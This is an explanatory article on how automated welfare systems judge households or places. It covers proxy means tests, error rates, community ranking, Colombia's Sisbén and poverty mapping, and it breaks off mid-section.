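# Judging individuals or places in automated welfare systems

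## Judging a person, a household or a place

Automated welfare systems are the databases, statistical formulas and matching software that governments use to decide who receives public support and which claims to check. Some compute a score for each household, while others assess whole areas, such as villages or city neighbourhoods, or batches of similar claims. They matter most where the state cannot look up what people earn. In developing countries, most potential recipients work informally and have no verifiable record of their earnings, so officials have to estimate poverty from other evidence (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012, *Targeting the Poor*). Mexico and Colombia have based their estimates on a household's assets and composition. India checks many claimants' identities using Aadhaar, a twelve-digit number linked to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph.

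In an invented family of five, the father drove a lorry until he fell ill last year, and the family now lives on the mother's sewing. They still have their large brick house from better times. Alatas and colleagues use a similar case, illness in a family with a big house, to show what an asset-based score will miss. Three government offices hold data relevant to the family.

A surveyor from the welfare office notes that a family has brick walls and a motorbike, and that the father went to secondary school. The office enters these details into a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's living standard from visible traits. The estimate is above the cut-off, so the office records the family as not poor.

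A second office ranks villages with a poverty map, a set of estimates for small areas that analysts build from surveys, censuses, satellite images or phone data. The family's village is among the poorest in the province, so the office makes every resident eligible for a food ration. Both the family and the owner of the rice mill qualify, since nobody has assessed either household.

The mother then applies for a child grant. A shopkeeper fills in the online form for her, as he does for half the village, and enters his own phone number each time. Software at the grants office finds forty claims with the same phone number and raises a cluster alert, a warning about a group of claims that share a feature. An official holds all forty until someone can check them.

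So within a month the same family is classed as not poor, as poor and as suspect, even though no software has failed and nobody has entered a wrong figure.

### What the state attributes, and to whom

Arguments about these systems often treat two questions as one. The first is what the state attributes to people. It may assign a need score, which estimates likely poverty and leads to help, or a fraud flag, which marks likely wrongful claiming and leads to checks or loss of benefit. The second is who receives the score or flag. In individual-level attribution, the state scores or flags one person or household using data about that person or household. In group attribution, the score or flag is given to a place or a set of people, and officials apply it to every member.

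A system can treat either a single household or a group as in need or as suspect. The asset score marks a single household as in need, the village ranking marks a group as in need, and the cluster alert marks a group as suspect. A system could also have flagged the family individually for possible fraud, for example because the income on its form differed from an employer's record.

A false "not poor" and a false "suspect" both leave the family without its benefit, but in different ways. *Evaluating the Targeting Effectiveness of Social Transfers* (Devereux, Masset and colleagues, 2015) summarises a model by the economists Coady and Parker that divides enrolment into knowing about a programme, applying to it and being accepted. A false "not poor" excludes the family at the acceptance stage. The family never joins the list, so it has no payment to lose, and it may not learn how close it came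 to the cut-off.

A false fraud flag affects people who have already applied for a benefit or already receive it. The flag itself does not reduce their payments, but they lose money when an office suspends payment during the check, when they cannot find a document in time, or when an official treats the flag as proof of fraud. The office's procedure therefore matters as much as the software's accuracy. A need score can bring a family onto the list as well as keep it off, while a fraud flag can only slow a claim or end it.

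### Counting the errors

Researchers usually report two error rates. Exclusion error is the share of people who should receive a benefit but do not. Inclusion error is the share of recipients who should not receive it.

The counts in the table come from an experiment that Alatas and colleagues ran in Indonesia. In 640 sub-villages, averaging 54 households each, the government paid a one-off transfer of about $3. It chose recipients by a proxy means test in some places, by a village meeting in others, and by a combination of the two in the rest. The researchers had surveyed household spending beforehand, so they could compare who got the money with who fell below a poverty line of roughly $2 a day, adjusted for local prices. The table pools all three methods, and its four inner counts are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

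| Households in the sample | Received the transfer | Did not receive it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 953 | 1,075 | 2,028 |
| Not poor | 745 | 2,980 | 3,725 |
| Total | 1,698 | 4,055 | 5,753 |

Exclusion error is 1,075 out of 2,028, or 53 percent. Inclusion error is 745 out of 1,698 recipients, or 44 percent. Alatas and colleagues report inclusion error as 20 percent because they divide the 745 households by all the non-poor instead. Both conventions are in use, so error rates from two programmes are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

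The sample contains 2,028 poor households but only 1,698 recipients, so even perfect selection would have excluded 330 poor households, about 16 percent. This shortfall bears on an old argument about whether it is worse to exclude poor people or to include people who aren't poor. Devereux and colleagues cite analysts who would weight exclusion errors several times more heavily, because failing a destitute person does more harm than paying a comfortable one. In *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* (2022), the World Bank says the answer depends on the budget. If there is too little money to cover all the poor, every non-poor recipient takes a poor household's place, so reducing inclusion errors also reduces exclusion errors. If there is enough for everyone in need, paying some non-poor people wastes money but doesn't exclude anyone who is poor.

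The word "should" in both definitions can also refer either to the programme's own rules or to poverty. Devereux and colleagues separate errors in implementation, where officials fail to apply the rules, from errors by design, where the rules themselves miss poor people. They imagine a country that pays a pension to everyone over 60, where some younger people are poor but no older person is. If every pension arrives, the programme has no errors by its own rules, but its inclusion and exclusion errors are both 100 percent when judged by poverty. The lorry driver's family is a case of error by design, because the surveyor followed rules that left out the illness.

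Neither rate shows which step went wrong. If a fraud check had mistakenly removed 50 of the 953 poor recipients, exclusion error would have risen from 53 to 55 percent, but the new figure would not have distinguished those 50 families from the ones who never got onto the list.

### People inside the household

A household score counts as individual-level attribution because it rests only on data about that household, but it isn't a judgement of a person. Slater and Farrington (2009) observe in *Targeting of Social Transfers* that programmes selecting on poverty generally assess households, while those selecting on a social category, such as old age or disability, look at individuals.

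Poverty measures usually divide a household's total consumption by its number of members, as if they shared equally. When they don't, the score misstates how poor individual members are. If a widow lives in her son's house, his motorbike counts in her score even if he never gives her money. Fraud checks can also treat the household as a unit, so that one son's undeclared job puts the whole household's benefit under review. People outside any household are even harder to score. Devereux and colleagues report that when Mongolia opened its child grant to all children, it still missed some, including children living outside a family.

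### From the average to the member, and back

A village average cannot show whether a particular family in the village is poor. Inferring something about an individual from a group average is called the ecological fallacy ("ecological" here means that the data describe areas). The standard demonstration is *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, published by the American sociologist Robinson in 1950. In the 1930 United States census, about 10 percent of foreign-born people aged ten and over were illiterate, compared with 3 percent of the native-born, so foreign birth and illiteracy had a weak positive correlation across individuals (0.118). Across the 48 states, the correlation between the percentage of foreign-born residents and the percentage of illiterate residents was −0.526. Someone with only the state figures would have concluded that immigrants were more literate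 than the native-born. The state correlation was negative because immigrants tended to live in states with high literacy.

State percentages come from totals, and totals do not fix how two traits combine in particular people. Robinson put the relation into an equation, which rearranges to

$$r = \eta_X \eta_Y \, r_e + \sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}\; r_w$$

Here *r* is the correlation across all individuals, *r*ₑ is the correlation between the area percentages, and *r*ᵥᵥ is the average correlation among people in the same area. Each η² is the share of a trait's variation that lies between areas. When most variation lies within areas, the η terms are small and the area correlation contributes little to the individual correlation.

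Most of the variation in living standards does seem to lie within areas rather than between them. World Bank researchers found in *Understanding the Sources of Spatial Disparity and Convergence* that spatial factors explained 26 percent of the variance in (log) spending per person in Bangladesh in 2010, down from over a third in 2000. In rural areas, they explained only about 20 percent. Knowing where a Bangladeshi family lived helped to estimate its spending, but left most of the variation unexplained.

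A government can still reasonably pay everyone in a village, knowing that some are comfortable, if it decides that sorting households would cost too much or do too much harm. Officials commit the fallacy when they treat the village's poverty rate as a fact about each resident. The same mistake is more serious with a cluster alert, because forty claims with one phone number may be a reason to ask the shopkeeper about them, but they are not evidence that any particular mother lied.

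The opposite mistake, which epidemiologists call the individualistic fallacy, is to look only at households and miss causes that act on everyone in a place. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* (Loney and Nagelkerke, 2014) gives the example of poverty, where the deprivation of the area someone lives in matters in addition to that person's own. Robinson's paper may have encouraged the mistake. A public health team that reworked his study found no fault in the calculations but objected to the lesson he and later readers drew from them, according to *New Look at Classic Study Shows Overemphasis on Individual-Level Data* (Harvard Medical School).

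Ravallion and Wodon (1997), in *Poor areas, or only poor people?*, found that living standards in Bangladesh varied by location even after accounting for household traits such as schooling and land. The differences were sizable and fairly stable. Because households with the same traits were better off in some places than in others, a household formula that ignores location will give two matching families the same score even when one is much poorer.

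These findings fit together because a place can affect everyone who lives there and still leave most of the differences between its residents unexplained.

### Where the line runs

Group attribution has a further weakness that household scores lack, because its results depend on how someone draws the group. Robinson's correlation between race and illiteracy rose with the size of the unit, from 0.203 across individuals to 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the census's nine large divisions. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem, and it also arises when areas stay the same size and only their borders move.

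Changing the size of the areas a programme judges can change who is eligible, even if nobody's circumstances change. Suppose four hamlets of 100 households each have 80, 60, 40 and 20 poor households, and a programme pays everyone in any area where at least 55 percent of households are poor. If officials judge each hamlet separately, the two poorest qualify. The programme pays 200 households and reaches 140 of the 200 poor ones, so exclusion error is 30 percent. If the ministry instead combines the first hamlet with the third and the second with the fourth, the first pair qualifies with a poverty rate of 60 percent, and the second pair, at 40 percent, does not. The programme still pays 200 households but reaches only 120 poor ones, so exclusion error rises to 40 percent. Sixty poor households lose their eligibility and forty others gain it.

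### When neighbours do the judging

Community-based selection is a form of individual-level attribution, because residents, or a committee of them, judge the households around them one at a time. It can look like group attribution because it happens in a village and people talk of "the community" deciding. Slater and Farrington add that these residents and committees rarely set the criteria, which usually come from the government.

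Ethiopia's Productive Safety Net Programme judges both places and households. According to Slater and Farrington, officials first separate districts with secure food supplies from those without, then narrow the choice to villages and sub-villages. A local committee there ranks the poorest households by what it knows of their food shortages. A hungry household in a food-secure district gets nothing, because no committee considers it.

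In the Indonesian experiment, a facilitator hung a string across the meeting room, with one end for the poorest households and the other for the best-off. He drew household name cards in random order, asked the villagers which of two families was better off, and placed each card along the string until he had ranked every household. This took 1.7 hours on average. Neighbours could consider things no surveyor had recorded, such as a breadwinner's illness. Measured against the spending survey, the meetings had an error rate three percentage points higher than the proxy means test, though they did at least as well at finding the very poorest. They also drew 60 percent fewer complaints. Fatigue explains part of the gap in accuracy, because the rankings beat the formula early in a meeting and got worse as it went on. Alatas and colleagues attribute most of the gap to villagers having a different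 idea of poverty. For instance, villagers ranked widowed households as poorer than their spending implied, and it is not obvious that spending was the better measure.

Local leaders could use such meetings to steer money to their relatives. Alatas and colleagues found no sign of this, even where only leaders attended. That is somewhat reassuring, but the study used a single payment of $3, little more than a day's wage, so it is a weak test of whether leaders would favour relatives when more money is at stake. Indonesia's national programme paid about $10 a month.

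The government used geographic targeting to set the number of recipients in each sub-village before these meetings, and did not tell the villagers the number until they had finished ordering the cards. Households then received money in the order their neighbours had chosen, up to a limit based on an estimate about the place.

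## Scoring households with a proxy means test

In the Indonesian sub-villages that held no ranking meeting, officials picked recipients with a formula. Household surveys measure living standards directly, but they typically cover only 0.001 to 0.01 percent of a country's population, according to *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), a study of 34 countries. Interviewing everyone in that much detail would cost far too much, and people would have a reason to understate their living standards if doing so brought them money. In a proxy means test, researchers question a small sample in detail, and surveyors then ask everyone else only about things they can check at the door.

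### From a sample survey to a cutoff

*Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods* (Premand and Schnitzer, 2018) describes each stage of the proxy means test in Niger's cash transfer programme. Analysts started with a national survey from 2011 that recorded what households had bought or grown for their own use, over the previous seven days for food and up to twelve months for items such as clothes. They then ran a regression on the survey data, a statistical procedure that finds the weights that best predict one quantity from others. The regression predicted consumption from family composition, housing, land, livestock and assets, with separate weights for pastoral, agro-pastoral and farming zones.

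Four years later, private firms visited all 54,051 households in 318 villages with a two-page questionnaire that took about half an hour. Where the programme used the formula, it computed a score for each household and gave places to the lowest scorers until it had filled the village's quota.

In symbols, the score of household *i* is

$$\hat{y}_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{i1} + \beta_2 x_{i2} + \dots + \beta_K x_{iK}$$

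Each *x* is a trait, such as the number of people in the household, or 1 for brick walls and 0 for anything else. Each β is a weight, and the regression chooses the weights that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual values in the sample. The predicted value ŷ is usually the logarithm of consumption per person. Using logarithms keeps a few rich households from dominating the fit and turns each weight into a proportional effect. For example, a weight of 0.30 on owning a motorbike means that owners consume about 35 percent more per person than otherwise similar households.

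With invented weights, the lorry driver's family of five scores as follows.

| Trait | Family's value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | 4.00 |
| People in the household | 5 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Brick walls | yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Motorbike | yes | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Father went to secondary school | yes | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Score** | | | **4.25** |

Undoing the logarithm gives a predicted consumption of about $70 per person per month. If the cutoff is $60, the family does not qualify. Suppose they have actually consumed only $40 each per month since the father fell ill. The formula does not include illness, so the prediction is unchanged. If they sell the motorbike before the surveyor comes, the score falls to 3.95, the prediction drops to $52 and they qualify.

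The cutoff can be a fixed line, like the $60 here, or a quota, as in Niger. Under a quota, the family's result also depends on its neighbours' scores. The choice between them affects error rates more than one might expect.

### Errors that perfect data would leave

Even when a surveyor records every trait correctly, households with identical traits can have very different living standards, for reasons such as illness, a bad harvest or money from a relative abroad. The usual measure of a formula's fit is R², the share of the variation in consumption that the traits explain. *Hit and Miss* (Kidd and Athias, 2020) reports that R² is generally between 40 and 60 percent for proxy means tests.

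The leftover variation also biases the scores of the poorest. A regression predicts the average for households with given traits, and the very poor are mostly people who are doing worse than their traits suggest. If μ is the average of log consumption, then among households whose true value is *y*, the average score is

$$E[\hat{y} \mid y] = \mu + R^2\,(y-\mu)$$

With an R² of one half, a household whose consumption is far below the average typically gets a score only half as far below. Scores for rich households are pulled toward the average in the same way. This halving is exact when scores and consumption jointly follow a bell curve, and a fair approximation otherwise.

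A rough calculation shows how much the formula can overestimate poor households' consumption. Suppose log consumption follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7, the formula explains half of the variation, and the poorest 20 percent count as poor. The poor are then on average 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, but their scores are only 0.7 below it, so the formula overestimates their typical consumption by about 63 percent. *Reaching Poor People* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2017) found errors of similar size when it applied the method to household surveys from several African countries, with predicted consumption for the poorest fifth 50 to 100 percent higher than actual consumption.

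If the government uses the poverty line as the cutoff for these hypothetical scores, only 12 percent of households qualify, although 20 percent are poor. Exclusion error is 61 percent and inclusion error is 33 percent. Selecting the 20 percent of households with the lowest scores instead corrects for the compression of the scores, but exclusion error only falls to 43 percent, and inclusion error rises to the same figure. These results assume that the surveys contain no errors and that the formula was fitted to exactly the right population.

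Real surveys contain more errors, though these may matter less than one would fear. Premand and Schnitzer compared two interviews with the same households in Niger and estimated that recording errors raised the formula's inclusion error by at most 6 percentage points. Consumption in the original sample is also hard to measure. CERDI's *A very poor means test?*, a summary of work by the economist Jules Gazeaud, concludes that this makes the tests look more accurate than they are when the cutoff is an absolute poverty line, but makes little difference when the cutoff is relative, because the errors hardly change how households rank. Old data are a bigger worry. Using a 2011 formula in 2015 means assuming that a phone or a tin roof still indicates the same living standard, and using a score that has been on file for years means assuming that the household hasn't changed either.

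### Measured errors in Africa

Brown and colleagues tested the formulas on households whose consumption they already knew, so their results exclude errors caused by lost paperwork or corrupt officials. Across nine countries, a basic test had an average exclusion error of about 72 percent and an average inclusion error of about 37 percent, according to the published figures cited in Yamin's *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2026). A 2017 article by Brown and colleagues, which drew on an earlier version of the study, put the average exclusion error at 80 percent, with a range from 55 percent in Nigeria to 95 percent in Ethiopia. The Ethiopian figure is probably so high largely because the scores were compressed, which left hardly any poor households below the fixed line.

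Some of this can be fixed. The journal version of *A poor means test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018) reports that methods focused on the poor generally did better than the standard regression. One such method, quantile regression, fits the lower part of the distribution instead of the average.

Whether the remaining errors make the tests useless depends on the alternative. Brown and colleagues found that, for a fixed budget, a common form of the test reduced poverty only slightly more than paying everyone the same amount. A flat payment to households with a simple trait, such as young children, did about as well. Premand and Schnitzer viewed the same simulations more favorably, calculating that a well-calibrated formula would cut the number of poor people by 23 percent, against 14.5 percent for the universal payment. In a country the size of Niger, that is a difference of about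 350,000 people. On the Watts index, a poverty measure that gives extra weight to the poorest, the reductions were 48 and 22 percent, respectively.

Those differences are sizable, but Premand and Schnitzer's figures leave out the cost of running the test. Brown and colleagues also found that once they allowed for delays and for households' changing circumstances, the simpler methods reduced poverty more on average. The argument is therefore largely about how often a government can afford to repeat the survey.

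*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* finds that targeting saves a great deal in countries with few poor people, but that in some of the poorest countries universal payments cost little more than the best targeted ones. It estimates that transfers whose size depends on a household's observable traits could bring extreme poverty down from 13 to 1 percent in the 34 countries studied, for $211 billion a year. This is 19 percent of the cost of giving everyone an income at the poverty line, and four times what the same reduction in the poverty gap (the total amount by which poor people fall short of the line) would cost a government that could observe living standards perfectly.

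Even a perfect household score would miss many deprived people. Using nutrition data from 30 African countries, Brown and colleagues found that about three-quarters of underweight women and undernourished children lived outside the poorest fifth of households, and about half lived outside the poorest two-fifths. One reason was unequal sharing within families. Another was probably that poor and better-off households in the same impoverished area are exposed to the same diseases, and no household formula can capture that exposure.

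### How much of the error comes from the budget

The best-known cross-country figures come from Kidd and Athias, who used national surveys to check who received money from 42 schemes in 25 low- and middle-income countries. The 19 schemes and registries that used proxy means tests had an average exclusion error of 60 percent, while the four universal schemes all had exclusion errors below 10 percent. Kidd and Athias therefore concluded that governments should replace proxy means tests with universal benefits.

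The World Bank replies that some exclusion is inevitable when a budget is too small for everyone in need, as in the Indonesian experiment. But a small budget doesn't directly create exclusion error in Kidd and Athias's measure. If a scheme covers 7 percent of households, they treat the poorest 7 percent as its intended recipients and count how many of those it reached, so the scheme always has exactly enough places for its target group.

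Low coverage makes it much harder to reach the intended households. A lottery with places for 7 percent of households would miss 93 percent of the poorest 7 percent, while one with places for 45 percent would miss 55 percent of the poorest 45 percent. The last column below adds this lottery comparison to Kidd and Athias's results.

| Scheme | Coverage (%) | Exclusion error (%) | Error of a lottery (%) |
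|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay, Asignaciones Familiares | 45 | 29 | 55 |
| Peru, Juntos | 16 | 46 | 84 |
| Philippines, Pantawid | 23 | 48 | 77 |
| Colombia, Familias en Acción | 23 | 59 | 77 |
| Kenya, Hunger Safety Net Programme | 20 | 69 | 80 |
| Indonesia, Program Keluarga Harapan | 7 | 82 | 93 |
| Guatemala, Mi Bono Seguro | 7 | 96 | 93 |

Uruguay's test had the lowest error, but Peru's beat a lottery by a wider margin. Guatemala's did no better than a lottery. Kidd and Athias acknowledge that error tends to fall as coverage rises (the correlation across the 19 schemes was −0.80), and they rank the tests by how far each lies from that trend. Once they set aside India, where they suspect corruption, Colombia and Kenya look worst.

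The World Bank's point applies fully to the other measure, the share of the poorest 20 percent of households that a scheme leaves out. Indonesia's programme left out 85 percent of them. It had places for only 7 percent of all households, so even perfect selection would have reached only 35 percent of the poorest group. The limited budget therefore accounts for 65 of the 85 percentage points, and selection for the other 20.

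Both sides can accept this arithmetic and still disagree, because Kidd and Athias do not treat the budget as fixed. They argue that better coverage is worth the extra cost. The World Bank's *A New Look at Old Dilemmas* (2022) argues for targeting on the grounds that putting poorer households first can often reduce poverty more, with targeted and universal programmes working side by side. A mathematical model in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the critics. In the model, adding places does far more good than an equal improvement in prediction when a programme serves only a small share of people. Better prediction is worth more if the programme already serves many people and predicts badly. The choice also depends on relative costs, since an extra place means paying another family every month, whereas an improved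 formula is a one-off expense spread over everyone.

### Colombia's Sisbén

Colombia has scored households since the mid-1990s through Sisbén, the System for Identifying Potential Beneficiaries of Social Programmes. Sisbén is separate from the country's housing strata, which classify homes for utility charges. Municipalities survey the households and the National Planning Department (DNP) sets the method. Many programmes apply their own cutoffs to the same database, so an error in the score can deprive a family of several benefits.

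Using one score for several programmes also gives people a reason to manipulate it. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) examined the first version of Colombia's Sisbén, which scored households from 0 to 100 and had a cutoff of 47 for several programmes. Without manipulation, about as many households should score just below the cutoff as just above it, and in the early years they did. Later, far more households scored just below it than just above, and this gap appeared around the time local officials were given the scoring algorithm. The gap was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were trading eligibility for votes.

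This evidence shows that some scores were tampered with, but it doesn't identify which households gained, because most families with a recorded score of 46 really did score 46. Premand and Schnitzer conclude that people are more likely to answer strategically once they understand a formula and it has been in use for some time. A government can respond by keeping the weights secret, but then honest families can't check their own scores.

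The third version of Sisbén measured living standards. In its 2016 policy document for Sisbén IV, the government argued that the new index should also estimate income, because social programmes were concerned above all with lack of income. Surveyors collected the data in 1,100 municipalities between 2017 and 2020, and Sisbén IV took effect in March 2021. According to slides published by CEPAL, the United Nations economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, machine-learning methods had the lowest exclusion and inclusion errors of the approaches the designers tested. Kidd and Athias's figure of 59 percent for Familias en Acción predates Sisbén IV, so it describes the older score.

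Sisbén IV replaced the numerical score with four groups. Group A is for extreme poverty, B for moderate poverty, C for households at risk of becoming poor and D for everyone else. Alcaldía de Cali's *Análisis Estadístico del Sisbén IV en el Distrito de Santiago de Cali* (2026) explains that the system ranks urban and rural households separately in each of the 32 departments. The official guide, Alcaldía de Cúcuta's *Sisben Abece* (2025), lists regional differences in purchasing power as a consideration in the grouping. The four groups contain 51 subgroups, from A1 to D21, and the Alcaldía de Cali warns residents that they cannot compare these with their old scores.

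Surveyors also switched from paper forms to mobile devices, and municipalities began sending changes daily instead of the whole database once a month, according to slides from DNP (2021). Even so, many households kept the same classification for years while their incomes and families changed.

Since then the government has begun to move away from the doorstep survey. A 2024 decree, published by Función Pública, provides for a gradual move from Sisbén to a Universal Income Registry (RUI) that can combine administrative records with the income households declare. El Cronista's *Reclasificación del Sisbén* (2026) reports that in January 2026 DNP started an update in which software checks households against other databases, and that some families may change groups as a result. El Cronista's *Cambia el Sisbén para siempre* (2026) lists health, education, employment, social security and tax records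 among the sources.

DNP has published a comparison of how the same 13.7 million households were grouped before and after one update. The size of group A changed by about 733,000 households.

For someone with a formal job, this is closer to an ordinary means test than to a proxy means test, because an employer's payroll record measures income directly. Payroll records should also show a job loss sooner than a survey would. Street traders leave few such records, so the registry will probably have to rely on proxies or on the traders' own word for these people, whose poverty was already the hardest to measure. Using records also introduces a new source of error, because a record that belongs to somebody else, or to last year, can now move a family out of group A without a surveyor visiting.

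### Better predictions and unequal errors

Machine learning can make a score more accurate overall and still serve some kinds of household worse than others. A regression, or any other method that minimises total error, does not necessarily make mistakes equally often among widows, farmers and city tenants. *Algorithmic Targeting of Social Policies* (Noriega-Campero and colleagues, 2020) tested this on the household scores of two countries. It found that newer prediction methods could have extended coverage to nearly a million more poor people without extra spending, but that both the existing formulas and the new ones had unequal error rates across groups unless the designers explicitly constrained them. Interviews with the institutions involved found no agreement on which kind of equality to aim for.

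The accuracy gains look smaller in later studies. According to Yamin's review, more flexible methods often improve targeting only modestly, and the improvement varies by country and by the measure used. Governments may also be able to improve targeting by changing how they use the predictions. They usually treat each estimate as exact and concentrate money on the households with the lowest scores, some of which are low by chance. Yamin instead adjusted each estimate for its uncertainty before dividing up the budget. In simulations for nine African countries, the adjusted rule reached about 1.8 times as many poor people as the usual one with the same formula and budget ceiling. On Yamin's main measure of success, a simple regression with the adjustment achieved 24.5 percent of what perfect information would, compared with 20.7 percent for an advanced machine-learning model without it.

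Accuracy and equal treatment conflict most plainly over location. Many formulas include a term for the region or district, because a household in a poor area is more likely to be poor. Kidd and Athias object that two households alike in everything but their address then get different scores, which is unfair to destitute people in better-off areas. The objection has force, but given the Bangladeshi evidence, dropping the term would be unfair to families in poor areas. Including the term makes part of a household's individual score a judgement about its area, and Kidd and Athias suspect that this part accounts for much of the result in many tests.

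Proxies that change slowly also put households in sudden trouble at a disadvantage. In Niger, Premand and Schnitzer counted the shocks, such as drought, illness or a death, that households had suffered in the past year. With each additional standard deviation in the number of shocks, a household's risk of wrongful exclusion rose by about 5 percentage points more under the formula than under community selection. Some newer scores, including one that Togo built from mobile phone records, use data that change faster than housing features such as the type of roof.

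### A formula or the neighbours

In the Indonesian trial, village meetings were slightly less accurate than the formula at identifying households with low spending, but residents preferred them. But the payment was only $3, so people had little reason to cheat.

Niger's trial paid selected households about $20 a month for two years. The government randomly assigned each of the 318 villages to one of three selection methods: a proxy means test, selection by the community, or a second formula that predicted food insecurity. Each village in the community group chose three committees of five people, one of leaders, one of women who were not leaders, and one mixed group of non-leaders. Working separately, each committee placed cards representing households on a red, yellow and green board according to how well the household could meet its needs over the year. The programme then averaged the three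 rankings, ignoring any that was far out of line with the other two. Officials had already used the formula to remove about the best-off 7 percent of households, so the community method did not rely solely on neighbours' judgement.

The proxy means test was better than the committees at identifying households with low consumption. The households it selected consumed 15 percent less per person than those the committees chose, and their poverty rate was 8 percentage points higher. Premand and Schnitzer found no consistent difference between the two methods on most other measures, including food security, assets, income and child malnutrition. This is not very surprising, because the formula's designers built it to predict consumption. The formula also matched residents' views of who was poor about as well as the committees did, unlike in Indonesia.

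In the villages studied, 85 percent of households were below the national poverty line, but the programme had places for only 43 percent of all households. Even a flawless selection method would therefore have excluded 49 percent of poor households.

When more money was at stake, there were signs of self-dealing. The mixed committee was 20 percentage points more likely to select its own members' households than other households of similar means, and the leaders' committee was 14 points more likely. The women's committee showed no significant bias. Averaging the rankings cut the advantage to about 8 points, which was borderline statistically significant. Members' relatives did no better than other households.

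The committees' local knowledge also had gaps. The average household was known to 73 percent of the others in its village, and each committee on its own was more likely to overlook people whom few neighbours knew. Combining the three rankings removed this problem, probably because different committees knew different people.

Residents were satisfied under every method, with 89 percent saying they were satisfied or very satisfied. People who had received nothing were more willing to see a formula used again than a committee, the reverse of the Indonesian result. Suspicion may explain the difference, since 48 percent of respondents believed that committee members might try to benefit themselves. In Niger, fifteen people ranked everyone else for a meaningful payment, while many of the Indonesian meetings were open to the whole village and the payment was trivial.

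Communities can also accept a proxy means test without understanding it. They often don't understand how the test works, according to the World Bank's *Addition of Quantitative Information to the Decision-Making Process*. Every method that sorts households treats some neighbours differently from others, which can do harm. In Indonesia, Cameron and Shah (2014) associated payments to ineligible households with more crime and less participation in community groups. Yamin notes the contrast with eligible households who were missed, for whom they found no significant association. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, inclusion errors do social harm as well as waste money.

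At national scale, selection by communities has been as uneven as selection by formula. Kidd and Athias put the exclusion error of Vietnam's list of poor households, which covers about a tenth of households, at 49 percent, among the best results in their study. For Ethiopia's Productive Safety Net Programme the figure was 81 percent. Several African programmes combine the two approaches by running the formula on households that the community has nominated. In Tanzania the formula rejected only 3 percent of the nominated households, so it added expense with little effect on who was selected.

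## Scoring places with poverty maps

A government that selects places with a poverty map needs an estimate for every place, though it doesn't have to visit every household. Household surveys alone can't supply these estimates. One annual round of the Demographic and Health Survey (DHS), a standard household survey in poorer countries, typically costs $1.5 to 2 million per country, according to *Poverty Mapping* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It visits no households in most places and only a few in the rest. If surveyors interview 20 households in a village and eight are poor, the estimated poverty rate is 40 percent, but the margin of error runs from about 19 to 61 percent, so the village could be one of the better-off or one of the poorest. Small-area estimation, a branch of statistics, addresses this problem by combining a sparse survey with other data that cover everybody.

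### Combining a survey with a census

The economists Elbers, Lanjouw and Lanjouw published the classical method in 2003. It combines a census, which reaches every household but usually doesn't ask about income or spending, with a survey that asks a few thousand households about these in detail. In *Poverty alleviation through geographic targeting* (2007), Elbers, Fujii and colleagues used poverty maps made this way for three countries. The map for Cambodia combined a 1997 survey of 6,010 households with a 1998 census of about 2.15 million.

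Analysts first fit a regression to the survey, much as they would for a proxy means test, using only traits that the census also recorded. For household *h* in place *c*, the model is

$$\ln y_{ch} = x_{ch}'\beta + u_c + e_{ch}$$

Here *y* is consumption per person, *x* lists the household's traits, and β gives their weights. *u* is the effect on consumption of things shared by everyone in the place, such as a bad road, and *e* is the effect of things particular to the household, such as an illness.

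The analysts then apply the weights to every household in the census. The resulting predictions bunch around the average, so counting those below the poverty line would give the wrong number of poor people. To correct for this, the analysts simulate the errors. A computer draws a random *u* for each place and a random *e* for each household, and varies the weights to reflect the uncertainty in estimating them. This gives every household a simulated level of consumption, from which the computer calculates a poverty rate for each area. It repeats this 100 times. The average of the 100 rates is the area's score, and their standard deviation is its standard error.

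The method works better for places than for households because household errors largely cancel out when averaged. In the earlier hypothetical example, log consumption had a standard deviation of 0.7 and the formula explained half the variation, so the typical error for one household is about 0.5. Suppose a tenth of the unexplained variance is common to everyone in a village. With 1,000 households, the individual errors average out to less than 0.02, but the common part, *u*, stays at about 0.16 however many households there are. The error in the village average is therefore about a third of the error for one household, and nearly all of it comes from *u*.

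Later methods try to estimate *u* from the area's own survey interviews. Acero, Molina and Marín (2025), in *Small Area Estimation of General Indicators in Off-Census Years*, describe one, called empirical best prediction, as much more efficient than the 2003 method, especially where areas differ strongly for reasons the traits miss. It corrects the model's prediction by a fraction of the gap between the interviews and the model:

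$$\gamma_c = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2/n_c}$$

The two variances are those of *u* and *e*, and *n* is the number of households interviewed in the area. In the example, 20 interviews would give a fraction of 0.69. With no interviews, the fraction is zero and the score comes entirely from the model. The World Bank has since adopted a version of this approach.

### Turning a map into payments

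A government that uses a poverty map to pay people ranks areas by poverty, sets a cutoff and gives the same amount to every resident of the areas above it. Some governments rank localities by a census index of deprivation instead of estimated consumption, as Mexico did with its marginality index.

Elbers and colleagues simulated a simple rule of this type. It sets the payment by dividing the budget by the number of poor people in the country, then pays everyone in the poorest area, everyone in the next poorest, and so on until the money runs out. Because better-off residents of these areas are paid too, the money runs out before it reaches all the poor.

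They also simulated an optimal rule that varies the amount by area. The poorest area receives money until its poverty gap per resident has fallen to that of the second-poorest, then both receive money until they match the third, and so on. This does more for the poor, but it is harder to explain to a village that gets less than its neighbour.

### Inequality between areas and within them

Suppose villages A and B each have two families, all of the same size. The families in A live on $30 and $70 per person a month, and those in B live on $50 and $90. The poverty line is $60, and the programme can pay for only one village. A perfectly accurate map shows that A is poorer, with an average of $50 against $70 in B. Paying A reaches the family on $30, but it wastes money on the family on $70 and misses the family on $50 in B.

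A more accurate map can't help, because this one has no errors. The variation in living standards splits exactly into two parts:

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_c p_c(\mu_c-\mu)^2 + \sum_c p_c\,\sigma_c^2$$

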